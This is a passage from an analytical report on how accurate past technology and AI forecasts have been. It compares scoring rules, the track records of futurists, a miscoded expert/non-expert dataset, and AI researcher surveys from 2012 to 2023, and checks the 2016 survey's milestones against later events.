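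Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A 25-year forecast for 2020 would succeed only if the event happened between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If that forecast was for a drone that flew in 2005, it would fail because the drone came too early. Kott and Perconti would count the same forecast as successful, because they asked only whether the technology existed by the deadline.

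Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the 30% rule to a broader sample in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Mullins took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and was able to check 435 of them. Of the technology forecasts, 37% succeeded, compared with 41% for population and 18% for the economy. Random guessing would have achieved about 21%. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten, but the rule allows a larger error over longer periods, nine years for a thirty-year forecast compared with three for a ten-year one.

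Whether Bhabha's prediction counts as correct depends on the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti also tried a very lenient test, which counted a forecast as correct if it pointed to a field where researchers had made significant progress and were still working. By that test, 89% of the forecasts on their list were correct, and so was Bhabha's.

| Rule | Bhabha's 1955 forecast of fusion |
|---|---|
| Electricity from fusion by 1975 | Wrong |
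| More energy out than in, within 30% of the horizon (1969 to 1981) | Wrong |
| A machine that confines hot fuel and produces some fusion by 1975 | Right |
| A promising field with active research | Right |

Readers therefore cannot compare percentages from different reviews without checking the rule each review used. Comparing fields within a review is safer, since Albright applied a single rule to every field, as did Kott and Perconti. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, although they could not explain why from their data.

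That result applies less well to human-level AI than it might seem to, because the successful computing forecasts were mostly about machines getting cheaper and spreading, which is also the part that Moravec got right. Some of the RAND panels' forecasts were closer to the singularity. They expected "high-IQ machines" by 2000, about 25 years too soon. They also considered a direct connection between brain and computer that would extend a person's intelligence, which is essentially Kurzweil's merger. The automation panel's median date for this was 2010. The science panel's was 2020, though at least a quarter of that panel answered "never". Brain implants had not increased anyone's intelligence by 2026.

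### Are futurists hopeless?

All these lists came from people who made forecasts for a living or on request. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted to test people who had thought seriously about the future but were famous for something else. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research, a small research consultancy, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century.

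Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, searched it for predictions, and paid contractors to help score them as right, wrong or ambiguous. It also rated how difficult each prediction would have seemed at the time. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead and omits the ambiguous ones.

| Writer | Training | All predictions | Technology alone | Difficult ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
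| Asimov | Doctorate in chemistry | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | Degree in mathematics and physics | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | US Naval Academy, then naval officer | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected huge factories to use cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before 2000. Heinlein made contradictory predictions about whether there would be a cure for the common cold.

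The main weakness of the scores is that most of the predictions had no date. Arb generally assigned these the same author's average horizon, so their scores reflect whether something happened more than when. Scorers also disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and its scores were generally harsher. The difficulty ratings also look doubtful, because Asimov and Clarke both did slightly better on the predictions rated difficult than on the whole set.

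Karnofsky rates Asimov as impressive, Clarke as solid and Heinlein as bad, and concludes that the three were collectively mediocre but far from clueless. He argues that people often get 40–50% of interesting long-range predictions right, but make this record look worse by presenting the predictions with great confidence. There is good evidence that forecasters are overconfident, but not that they are ignorant.

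Luu reached a much gloomier conclusion, finding that every futurist who could be graded had a poor record. To avoid choosing the futurists personally, Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and graded those whose predictions were old enough. The trend-watcher Patrick Dixon scored highest at 10%, Kurzweil got 7% on a list of his predictions from Wikipedia, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. Other futurists' predictions were too vague to grade.

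For comparison, Luu also assessed people remembered as having been right. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%. Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other early leaders of Microsoft gave time frames too vague to score, but Luu found their picture of the future uncannily accurate.

According to Luu, the unsuccessful futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, and seldom examined their past mistakes. The successful ones knew their subject in detail and learned from their errors. Kaku thought he had avoided the usual mistake. In his 1997 book *Visions*, he blamed other futurists' failures on their narrow individual viewpoints and said he had interviewed more than 150 scientists.

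This explanation is plausible, but Luu's evidence for it is thin. Luu chose the accurate forecasters from memory, and acknowledges that people remember those who turned out to be right. Yegge and the Microsoft leaders were also predicting their own industry, where forecasts tend to do better. Caplan's perfect record came mostly from betting against other people's bad predictions. Betting against dramatic change is a good way to win bets, but someone who always did so would have agreed with Rutherford in 1933 that atomic power was unrealistic.

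Luu and Karnofsky disagree less about the facts than about how accurate to expect forecasters to be. Whether 44% is a good score depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made, which nobody recorded, and Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark. He has also argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, an argument that depends on long-range forecasting having some value. *Dan Luu Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Luu treats the poor record as evidence against current efforts to predict the distant future.

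Karnofsky is right that the record does not justify ignoring long-range forecasts. But it is a much better reason to take a subject seriously than to trust any particular date, since most of the science fiction writers' correct predictions had no date. Luu's warning about big ideas applies most directly to forecasts like Kurzweil's, which depend on one trend continuing in every field at once.

### Too early or too late

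Studies by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues both concluded that forecasters are as likely to be too late as too early. But a timing error can be calculated only for an event that has happened. About 190 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's final analysis had not come true, so they were left out of the timing comparison. Forecasts of fusion power would be left out too, although they are among the clearest examples of dates that were too early.

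Judging experts only by the forecasts that came true can be misleading. In the sample, 19 of about 60 expert forecasts had come true, on average six years sooner than expected, which makes the experts look pessimistic. But when the other 40 or so are included, most of the wrong forecasts gave dates that were too early. Mullins also found that the RAND panel had predicted a light rocket weapon for infantry by 1984, although soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942.

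The reviews are also biased in the other direction, because a list of predicted inventions contains only things that somebody expected. It would never include Rutherford's error, which was to dismiss something that was about to happen, or an invention that nobody thought of. The reviews are therefore much better at catching premature dates than late ones. For the technologies that people did predict, the dates were clearly more often too early than too late.

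### Specialists on their own ground

In Mullins's comparison of methods, forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time, no better than guessing, while forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time. Fye and colleagues had found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, though not when. But in Mullins's later sample, only about a third of the events experts predicted occurred, compared with about two-thirds of those predicted from numerical trends.

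This is weaker evidence against experts than it appears. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study, in which RAND asked panels about breakthroughs such as the control of gravity. Many of the trend forecasts were United Nations projections of city populations, and those are easier to predict than breakthroughs, whichever method is used.

Specialists seem to have done better at predicting the spread of something that already worked than the discovery of something that did not. Army analysts and software executives did well when prototypes existed and they could see what their colleagues were building. Rutherford and Fermi were too cautious about a chain reaction, and Bhabha and the RAND panel were too hopeful about fusion, because nobody yet knew what the solution would look like. Clarke knew rocketry well enough to propose communications satellites in 1945, but in 1949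 he expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by 1983. By that year, two American landers had worked there.

A physics degree made no obvious difference to forecasters' accuracy. Kaku and Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who wrote about space colonies, were on Luu's list of futurists, and both did badly when they wrote about subjects far from their research. Myhrvold also has a doctorate in physics, but he was writing about software, the business he worked in.

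## 2012 to 2017: tests of whether experts' dates differ from other people's

We can score a 1955 forecast of fusion power because its date has passed, but in the 2010s most forecasts of human-level AI were still open. Researchers therefore tried an indirect test. If AI experts know something useful about when human-level AI will arrive, their dates should differ from those of people who know less. In the best-known test, the researchers reported no difference, but they had misread their own spreadsheet.

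### One year for each prediction

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had put together for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI. Many had no date, such as the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies, but 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

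Very few people had written down a year with a 50% chance attached, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year:

- For a range, he took the midpoint.
- For a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a survey, he took the median expert's answer.
- For a machine somewhat below or above human level, he used the date as it stood.

This took some guesswork, because "within thirty years" could mean a range with a midpoint 15 years away or a deadline. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same collection, points out that people who say AI will come "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean about the same thing, but Armstrong's rules could put their predictions 50 years apart.

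The paper then compared 62 predictions it attributed to experts with 33 it attributed to journalists, writers and amateurs. The last row of the table comes from the 2014 follow-up by Armstrong and colleagues and leaves out dates after 2100.

| | "Experts" | "Non-experts" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of predictions | 62 | 33 |
| Dates 16 to 25 years ahead | 21 (34%) | 13 (39%) |
| Standard deviation of the dates | 26 years | 27 years |

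Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and the time between each prediction and the date it gave showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from the failed ones, and that the experts had added nothing.

### The misread column

Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she traced the split between experts and non-experts to a column labelled "expert authority", one of eight that described how each person had arrived at a prediction. The label applied to exactly 62 predictions. It seems to have covered experts who relied on their intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons would therefore have counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated what AI researchers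 had told him would have counted as an expert.

I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Rodney Brooks all appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation Marvin Minsky called "made up", was classed as an expert. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, but thirty more were doubtful for other reasons, which is too many for the comparison to mean much.

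In a post with the same title as Grace's, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data. He argued that the wider case against expert dates still holds, because experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychologists have found that people rarely develop expertise at tasks like this one. The disagreement is good evidence, but the failures are weaker evidence because any date that passes before human-level AI arrives is necessarily wrong.

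Even with the right labels, the samples were too small to show that the groups were alike. Of the 62 expert predictions, 34% gave a date 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. These figures are compatible with experts being anywhere from 26 percentage points less likely to 15 points more likely than non-experts to choose such a date.

### Similar horizons and accuracy

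A proper comparison of horizons would not measure accuracy either. A prediction of "in twenty years" meant 1985 if made in 1965, which was wrong, and 2030 if made in 2010, which was still open in December 2026. The two predictions look identical in Armstrong and Sotala's graphs of horizons, but if human-level AI arrives in 2030, the 2010 prediction will be exactly right and the 1965 one 45 years too early.

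The failed predictions are a poor benchmark too. A prediction from 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if its horizon was 22 years or less, so the failed predictions were likely to have short horizons whatever the forecasters knew. In *AI timeline predictions*, his first account of the data, Armstrong accepted that modern experts might be right. But he thought it very unlikely that well-informed people's predictions would follow the same pattern as those of their badly informed predecessors.

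The cluster around twenty years may have formed because people repeated dates in the 2020s or 2030s, which Moravec and others had argued for from hardware trends. Anyone who did so in 2005 or 2010 was predicting about twenty years ahead. If this fully explained the cluster, horizons would have shrunk as those dates approached. AI Impacts found that they did not, with a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its horizon. This is only weak evidence that people just tend to say "twenty years", because most of the predictions were made within two decades of one another. However, the six oldest predictions that AI Impacts analysed, made before 1980, all had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years, and the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 64.

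Disagreement puts a firmer limit on accuracy. If a set of dates has a standard deviation of 26 years, their root-mean-square error must be at least 26 years, whichever year turns out to be right. But this limit applies to the individual predictions, and the middle of a widely scattered set can still be close, a point AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* made in 2015. The median of Armstrong's 95 dates was 2030, and it stayed there after AI Impacts cleaned up the data. By December 2026, 2030 looked like a rather good guess.

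### Forecasters and their own deaths

A popular explanation for singularity dates is that forecasters want to live to see the event. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked for people who publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to Brooks, who also worked at MIT, the two matched in every case. Maes did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, later turned the idea into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

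Kelly's law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He collected singularity predictions himself and found that about half did, assuming everyone lives to 100. This is weak support, because a forty-year-old would then have sixty years left, and most predictions of human-level AI are for less than sixty years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the claim that people pick a date near the end of their own lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, before or after. If predictions were spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after it, about 17% would fall in that range by chance, so 22% is not much of a cluster. In an earlier count, 6 of 37 predictions (16%) fell in the same range.

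AI Impacts has a better test, which doesn't require guessing when anyone will die. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, thirty-year-olds would expect it in about fifty years and sixty-year-olds in about twenty, so age would have a strong negative correlation with the number of years until the predicted date. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

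AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that the law might still apply to mind uploading or the singularity, which, unlike human-level AI alone, could save the forecaster from death. Kurzweil, born in 1948, fits this version quite well, because he expects medicine to start outpacing ageing when he is about 84. But one forecaster isn't enough to establish a law, and a date may be correct even if the forecaster hopes for it.

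### Who volunteers a date

AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing surveys, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing ones. It then sorted the forecasters by what they worked on. Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) try to build human-level AI directly, while most other AI researchers, at least in those years, worked on narrower problems. The medians below, from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, are for statements made since 2000.

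| Group | Statements | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

Armstrong repeated his analysis of horizons for each of these small groups, and Grace published the results. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of the AGI researchers' predictions, 47% of the futurists', 27% of the other AI researchers' and 13% of everyone else's. The percentages fit groups of 13, 15, 22 and 8, so the 13% is probably one person.

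Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, offered several possible reasons for the AGI researchers' early dates. They may be close enough to the work to see progress before others do. They may be too hopeful about their own projects, as most people are. Or people who already think human-level AI is near may be more likely to join the field. Each of these would produce early dates, so the dates alone can't distinguish between them. Inside knowledge would be a reason to trust AGI researchers' forecasts more, while optimism would be a reason to adjust their dates later.

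AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* leans towards the last explanation and estimates that the bias accounts for a difference of up to about two decades between AGI researchers' dates and those of other AI researchers. That estimate assumes that the AGI researchers, rather than the others, were wrong. If human-level AI arrives before 2042, the AGI researchers' median will have been closer, and progress up to December 2026 made arrival by then look likely. They could still have joined the field for poor reasons and been right by luck.

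All these people had chosen to make their views public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains why this favours early dates. People tend to publish views that will surprise their readers, and someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, while the rest may not. People who collect predictions can add to this bias. The original dataset counted Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitch Kapor on the Turing test as a prediction, but not Kapor's.

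This bias is smaller in surveys because people without strong views also answer them. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people and found that the survey medians were mostly zero to two decades later. AI researchers interviewed by Alexander Kruel gave a median of 2062, compared with 2051 in public statements, but AGI researchers gave him 2031, compared with 2033 in public. AI Impacts called the comparison rough and concluded that volunteering makes the median of public predictions too early by less than a decade. The 1972 poll of computer scientists fits this pattern, since most of the dates in it were much later than those in the famous quotations from Simon, Good and Minsky.

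### Walsh's survey

For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, surveyed 200 authors at leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news website. He asked everyone the same question in the same few weeks, which avoided the problem of sorting old quotations. The question was when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a computer that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The table gives the median answers.

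| Chance | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The experts' 90% dates, 2109 and 2118, are less exact than they look because they depend on how Walsh extended the scale. Beyond 2100, the form offered only "after 2100" and "never".

In Walsh's study, the experts' even-chance dates were more than twenty years later than the readers'. In AI Impacts' data, outsiders gave later dates than AI researchers. The results differ most likely because the two studies had very different outsiders. AI Impacts' were six people who had made public statements, while Walsh's were readers who followed a link from an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. Those readers were probably more impressed by AI than the general public, and 85% had a degree.

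The article may also have influenced their answers directly. It discussed a well-known 2013 study of which jobs machines could take over, and Walsh asked everyone to judge 70 occupations from that study. The readers' median was 37 occupations at risk, the same number as in the study. The median was 29 for the robotics experts and 33 for the AI experts. This could be a coincidence, but psychologists have often found that people's estimates drift towards a figure they have just seen.

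The result depends as much on which experts are surveyed as on which outsiders are. Walsh pointed out that an earlier survey of people working in AI, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had a median forecast of 2040, almost the same as his readers' 2039. Of its 170 respondents, 72 came from a conference on AGI.

Walsh concluded that there might be more time to prepare than the public feared, and that the public's expectations might need dampening. He named handling objects, common sense and understanding language as fundamental obstacles. Within nine years AI systems could converse fluently on almost any subject, although robots were still clumsy. By December 2026 it looked more likely than not that a machine would meet Walsh's definition before 2050, which would make his readers' forecasts closer than those of his AI experts. That would still be only one event, and a computer's win at poker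 would still have been a poor reason to expect AI soon.

### Practice and feedback

The psychologist Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that how well experts judge depends heavily on the task, which is a general reason to doubt experts' dates, however much they know. He found that livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters, accountants and physicists performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly.

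Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was impressively good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concluded that skilled intuition needs a situation with reliable clues to what will happen, and enough practice with feedback to learn those clues. A nurse in a unit for newborns can become good at spotting infections because there are early signs, she sees many infants, and blood tests soon show whether she was right.

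People who predict when human-level AI will arrive get almost no practice with feedback. A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day gets about 3,650 results in ten years, while an AI researcher who predicts a date for human-level AI gets none until the AI arrives or the date passes. Armstrong and Sotala found that only one of the helpful conditions on Shanteau's list clearly applied, namely that people expect some errors.

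Shanteau lists physicists among the good performers, but for their work in physics. Kahneman and Klein stress that expertise is usually uneven even within a profession. Auditors are good at judging unpaid invoices but may be much worse at noticing fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that physicists, mathematicians and chief executives "will generally be no more accurate than anyone else" about AI. They based this on Kahneman's work, not on their own database, so it is a reasonable expectation rather than a finding.

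The largest test of experts without good feedback is Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting, which preceded the Good Judgment Project. From the 1980s to 2003, 284 experts gave him more than 80,000 probabilities on political and economic questions, most of which had three possible outcomes. According to *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the study, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. They barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a 33% chance. They beat Berkeley undergraduates, but experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

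Kahneman and Klein add that the experts did no better than untrained people who read newspapers. So a little knowledge seems to help, but more adds almost nothing. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, drew the same conclusion from dozens of studies in other fields. If AI is similar, people who follow AI news could predict dates about as well as people who build AI. But politics has no trend as steady as the price of computing, so the comparison may be unfair to AI researchers. Later contests that scored them against superforecasters test this more directly.

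### What technical knowledge can do

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and a forecaster who calculates does not need to have seen the event before. AI Impacts notes that experts predicted the existence of the Higgs boson before anyone had observed it, and that they routinely predict the outcome of chemical reactions. Those experts had a well-tested theory, which nobody has for intelligence. AI researchers do have measured trends in computing power, cost and the efficiency of algorithms, and they know which of these matter.

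Experts also tend to do better when they turn their judgement into a formula. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg fitted an equation to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians, who had used personality tests to decide which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. The equations were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians, because an equation always gives the same answer for the same case. Similarly, the dates that Moravec calculated for hardware held up much better than his dates for robots that match people, which relied more on judgement.

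Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which needs only work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well, especially on other people's projects. To show how hard insight is to predict, Armstrong and Sotala ask how anyone would estimate the time needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. People who know the costs and the trends should have a real advantage in predicting human-level AI if it mostly needs bigger computers and steady improvements to known methods, but much less of one if it needs an idea that nobody has had.

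Armstrong and colleagues give an example of an outsider who beat the experts. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop had expected too much too soon. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI when he wrote *Alchemy and AI* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, as it did, and that researchers would struggle with context and ambiguous language. But he also claimed that computers would never be able to deal with ambiguous language, and by the 2020s they could.

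### Comparing physicists with computer scientists

None of these datasets separates physicists from other people. AI Impacts would have put most physicists under "others" or "futurists", and Walsh did not ask his readers what they had studied. The closest evidence is a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, in which people in computer science and in other academic fields gave similar answers. AI Impacts mentioned this result but had not examined it closely.

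A survey could easily find out whether the two professions expect different dates. Suppose answers within each profession vary as much as Armstrong's did, with a standard deviation of 26 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-year difference between the averages, at the usual 5% level of significance, the number needed in each profession is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 26² / 10² ≈ 106

Detecting a five-year difference would take about 424 respondents in each profession. Both professions would have to answer the same question at the same time, and the organisers should pick people from staff lists instead of inviting anyone interested in AI. They would also need a way to count people who answer "never", since those people give no date to average. They should report the answers of physicists who now work in AI separately.

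Such a survey would show which profession expects human-level AI sooner, but not which one forecasts better, because all the respondents would be predicting the same event. To compare accuracy, both professions would have to answer many questions that resolve within a year or two, such as what the best AI systems will score on a particular test. Suppose one profession's Brier score is better by 0.03 on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. A study would then need about 350 independent questions to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference.

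## Since 2013: surveys and forecasting contests checked against events

The main surveys and forecasting contests since 2013 show how AI researchers as a group have changed their minds, and the dates of many of the researchers' shorter-range forecasts have now passed. The results for physicists are not reported separately, so they can't be used to tell which profession predicts AI better. In two of the contests, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, so the two groups can be compared, which was not possible with Armstrong and Sotala's collection of old predictions.

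### From 2040 to 2061 and back to 2047

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked about a machine that could do most human professions, a question Walsh later reused. They approached 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for an even chance |
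|---|---|---|---|
| Attenders of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Attenders of conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

The group with the highest response rate also gave the earliest dates, and its median was 2040, the same as the overall median. Walsh pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. 2050 is a better summary of the views of mainstream AI researchers, although only 55 people in the last two groups replied.

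Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most, and let people choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of neural networks (40%) and large datasets (36%), the combination that later worked. Among the AGI group, which gave the earliest dates, 46% chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), a method that has contributed very little. None of the most-cited authors chose it.

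In 2016 a team led by Katja Grace ran a more systematic survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). They wrote to all 1,634 authors they could reach from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Their standard was much harder for AI to meet than Müller and Bostrom's because it covered every task instead of most professions. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found that the average reached a 50% probability in 2061.

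In that survey, where researchers had been undergraduates predicted when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Differences in technical knowledge seem unlikely to explain this 44-year gap, because both groups published at the same conferences. Seniority and citation counts did not clearly predict researchers' forecasts.

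Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and 164 completed the survey. Respondents gave an even chance that within 25 years machines could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and that within 50 years they could do 99%. They therefore expected the next 9% of tasks to take as long as the first 90%. This suggests that answers to survey questions about "every task" mostly reflect how long people think the hardest tasks will take.

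Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran the next large survey in 2019 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences as Grace's team and got a date of 2060 for human-level AI. They also went back to people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. As a group, these 49 had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, so human-level AI seemed eleven years further off than it had three years earlier. With so few people the change could be chance, but there is no sign that they were settling on a date.

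Grace's team repeated its survey in 2022 and in October 2023, when it wrote to authors from six publications instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both surveys.

| Year of survey | Replies | Response rate | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
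| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2018 | 164 | 40% | 90% of paid tasks, as well as a typical person | 2043 |
| 2019 | 524, of which 296 usable | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The date in the 2016 survey was later than in the 2013 survey, but the standard was harder, so the later date doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic. The drop from 2060 to 2047 is a real change of opinion, because the question was the same. The larger sample doesn't explain the drop, because researchers from the two conferences in the earlier survey gave answers similar to those of researchers from the four new publications. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the 14 months between those two surveys.

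However, for the 32 particular tasks that both surveys asked about, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the same researchers' expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. If researchers had worked out the date for "every task" from their expectations about individual tasks, it should not have moved by 13 years. Most of them had probably not worked it out at all, since only 7.6% reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

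According to Sarma and colleagues, the 2023 survey was still the latest large one in early 2026.

### All tasks or all occupations

Grace's team asked 1,714 people about tasks, which gave the 2047 date, and another 774 about occupations, which gave the 2116 date for full automation of labour.

These answers contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job, and full automation can't come later than HLMI. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The gap was also over sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it.

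Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but the two sets of questions differed in more than one word. People in the occupations group first gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about the hardest case first probably makes people give later dates. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some people may have answered about when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions, or thought of physical work only when they read about occupations.

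People most often named computer and mathematical work as the last to be automated, with 91 answers compared with 56 for healthcare. AI researchers seem to have thought their own kind of work unusually hard to automate.

A second wording effect was smaller but harder to excuse, because the two versions of the question were logically equivalent. The team gave half the respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. The first group's even-chance date for HLMI was 17 years away, or roughly 2040, and the second group's was 34 years away, or roughly 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

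So a newspaper could have accurately reported, from a single survey, that AI researchers expected machines to outperform people in 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116. Changes between surveys with identical wording are more reliable than any of those dates.

### The milestones of 2016

The 2016 survey also included 32 narrower milestones, and enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts. Between 24 and 52 people answered for each milestone. The even-chance dates below are counted from mid-2016.

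This report counts a milestone as met when somebody has publicly shown a machine doing everything in the description, whether or not anyone sells it. This rule is slightly stricter than the later surveys' definition of "feasible", which required only that one of the best-funded laboratories could build such a machine within a year if it chose to. That may be true well before anyone builds one.

| Milestone | Even chance by | When a machine did it | The forecast was |
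|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Not by 2023 | At least 4 years too early |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | About right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2025 | At least 3 years too early |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 | About right |
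| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | 2022 or 2023 | About 3 years too late |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 | Not by 2026 | Still open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too late |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026 on a lenient reading | 33 years too late, or still open |

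Several of these milestones require judgment about whether or when they were met. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the game played in the World Series main event. It never entered the tournament, but the result counts because the milestone was about playing well enough to win. Translation had no single moment of success, and one could argue for a date a year or two before or after 2023. Robots had folded clothes in public by 2025, but more slowly than a shop employee. A machine had already beaten one of the best Go players before the survey, so the researchers asked about winning with only as much practice as a human gets. The program that won had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, while its opponent had played about 50,000 in his life.

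In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The best student had scored 90. The last milestone is the most open to dispute because it requires the machine to choose the theorems as well as prove them. AI systems were solving research problems by 2026, but people had posed most of those problems, so a strict judge would not yet count the milestone as met.

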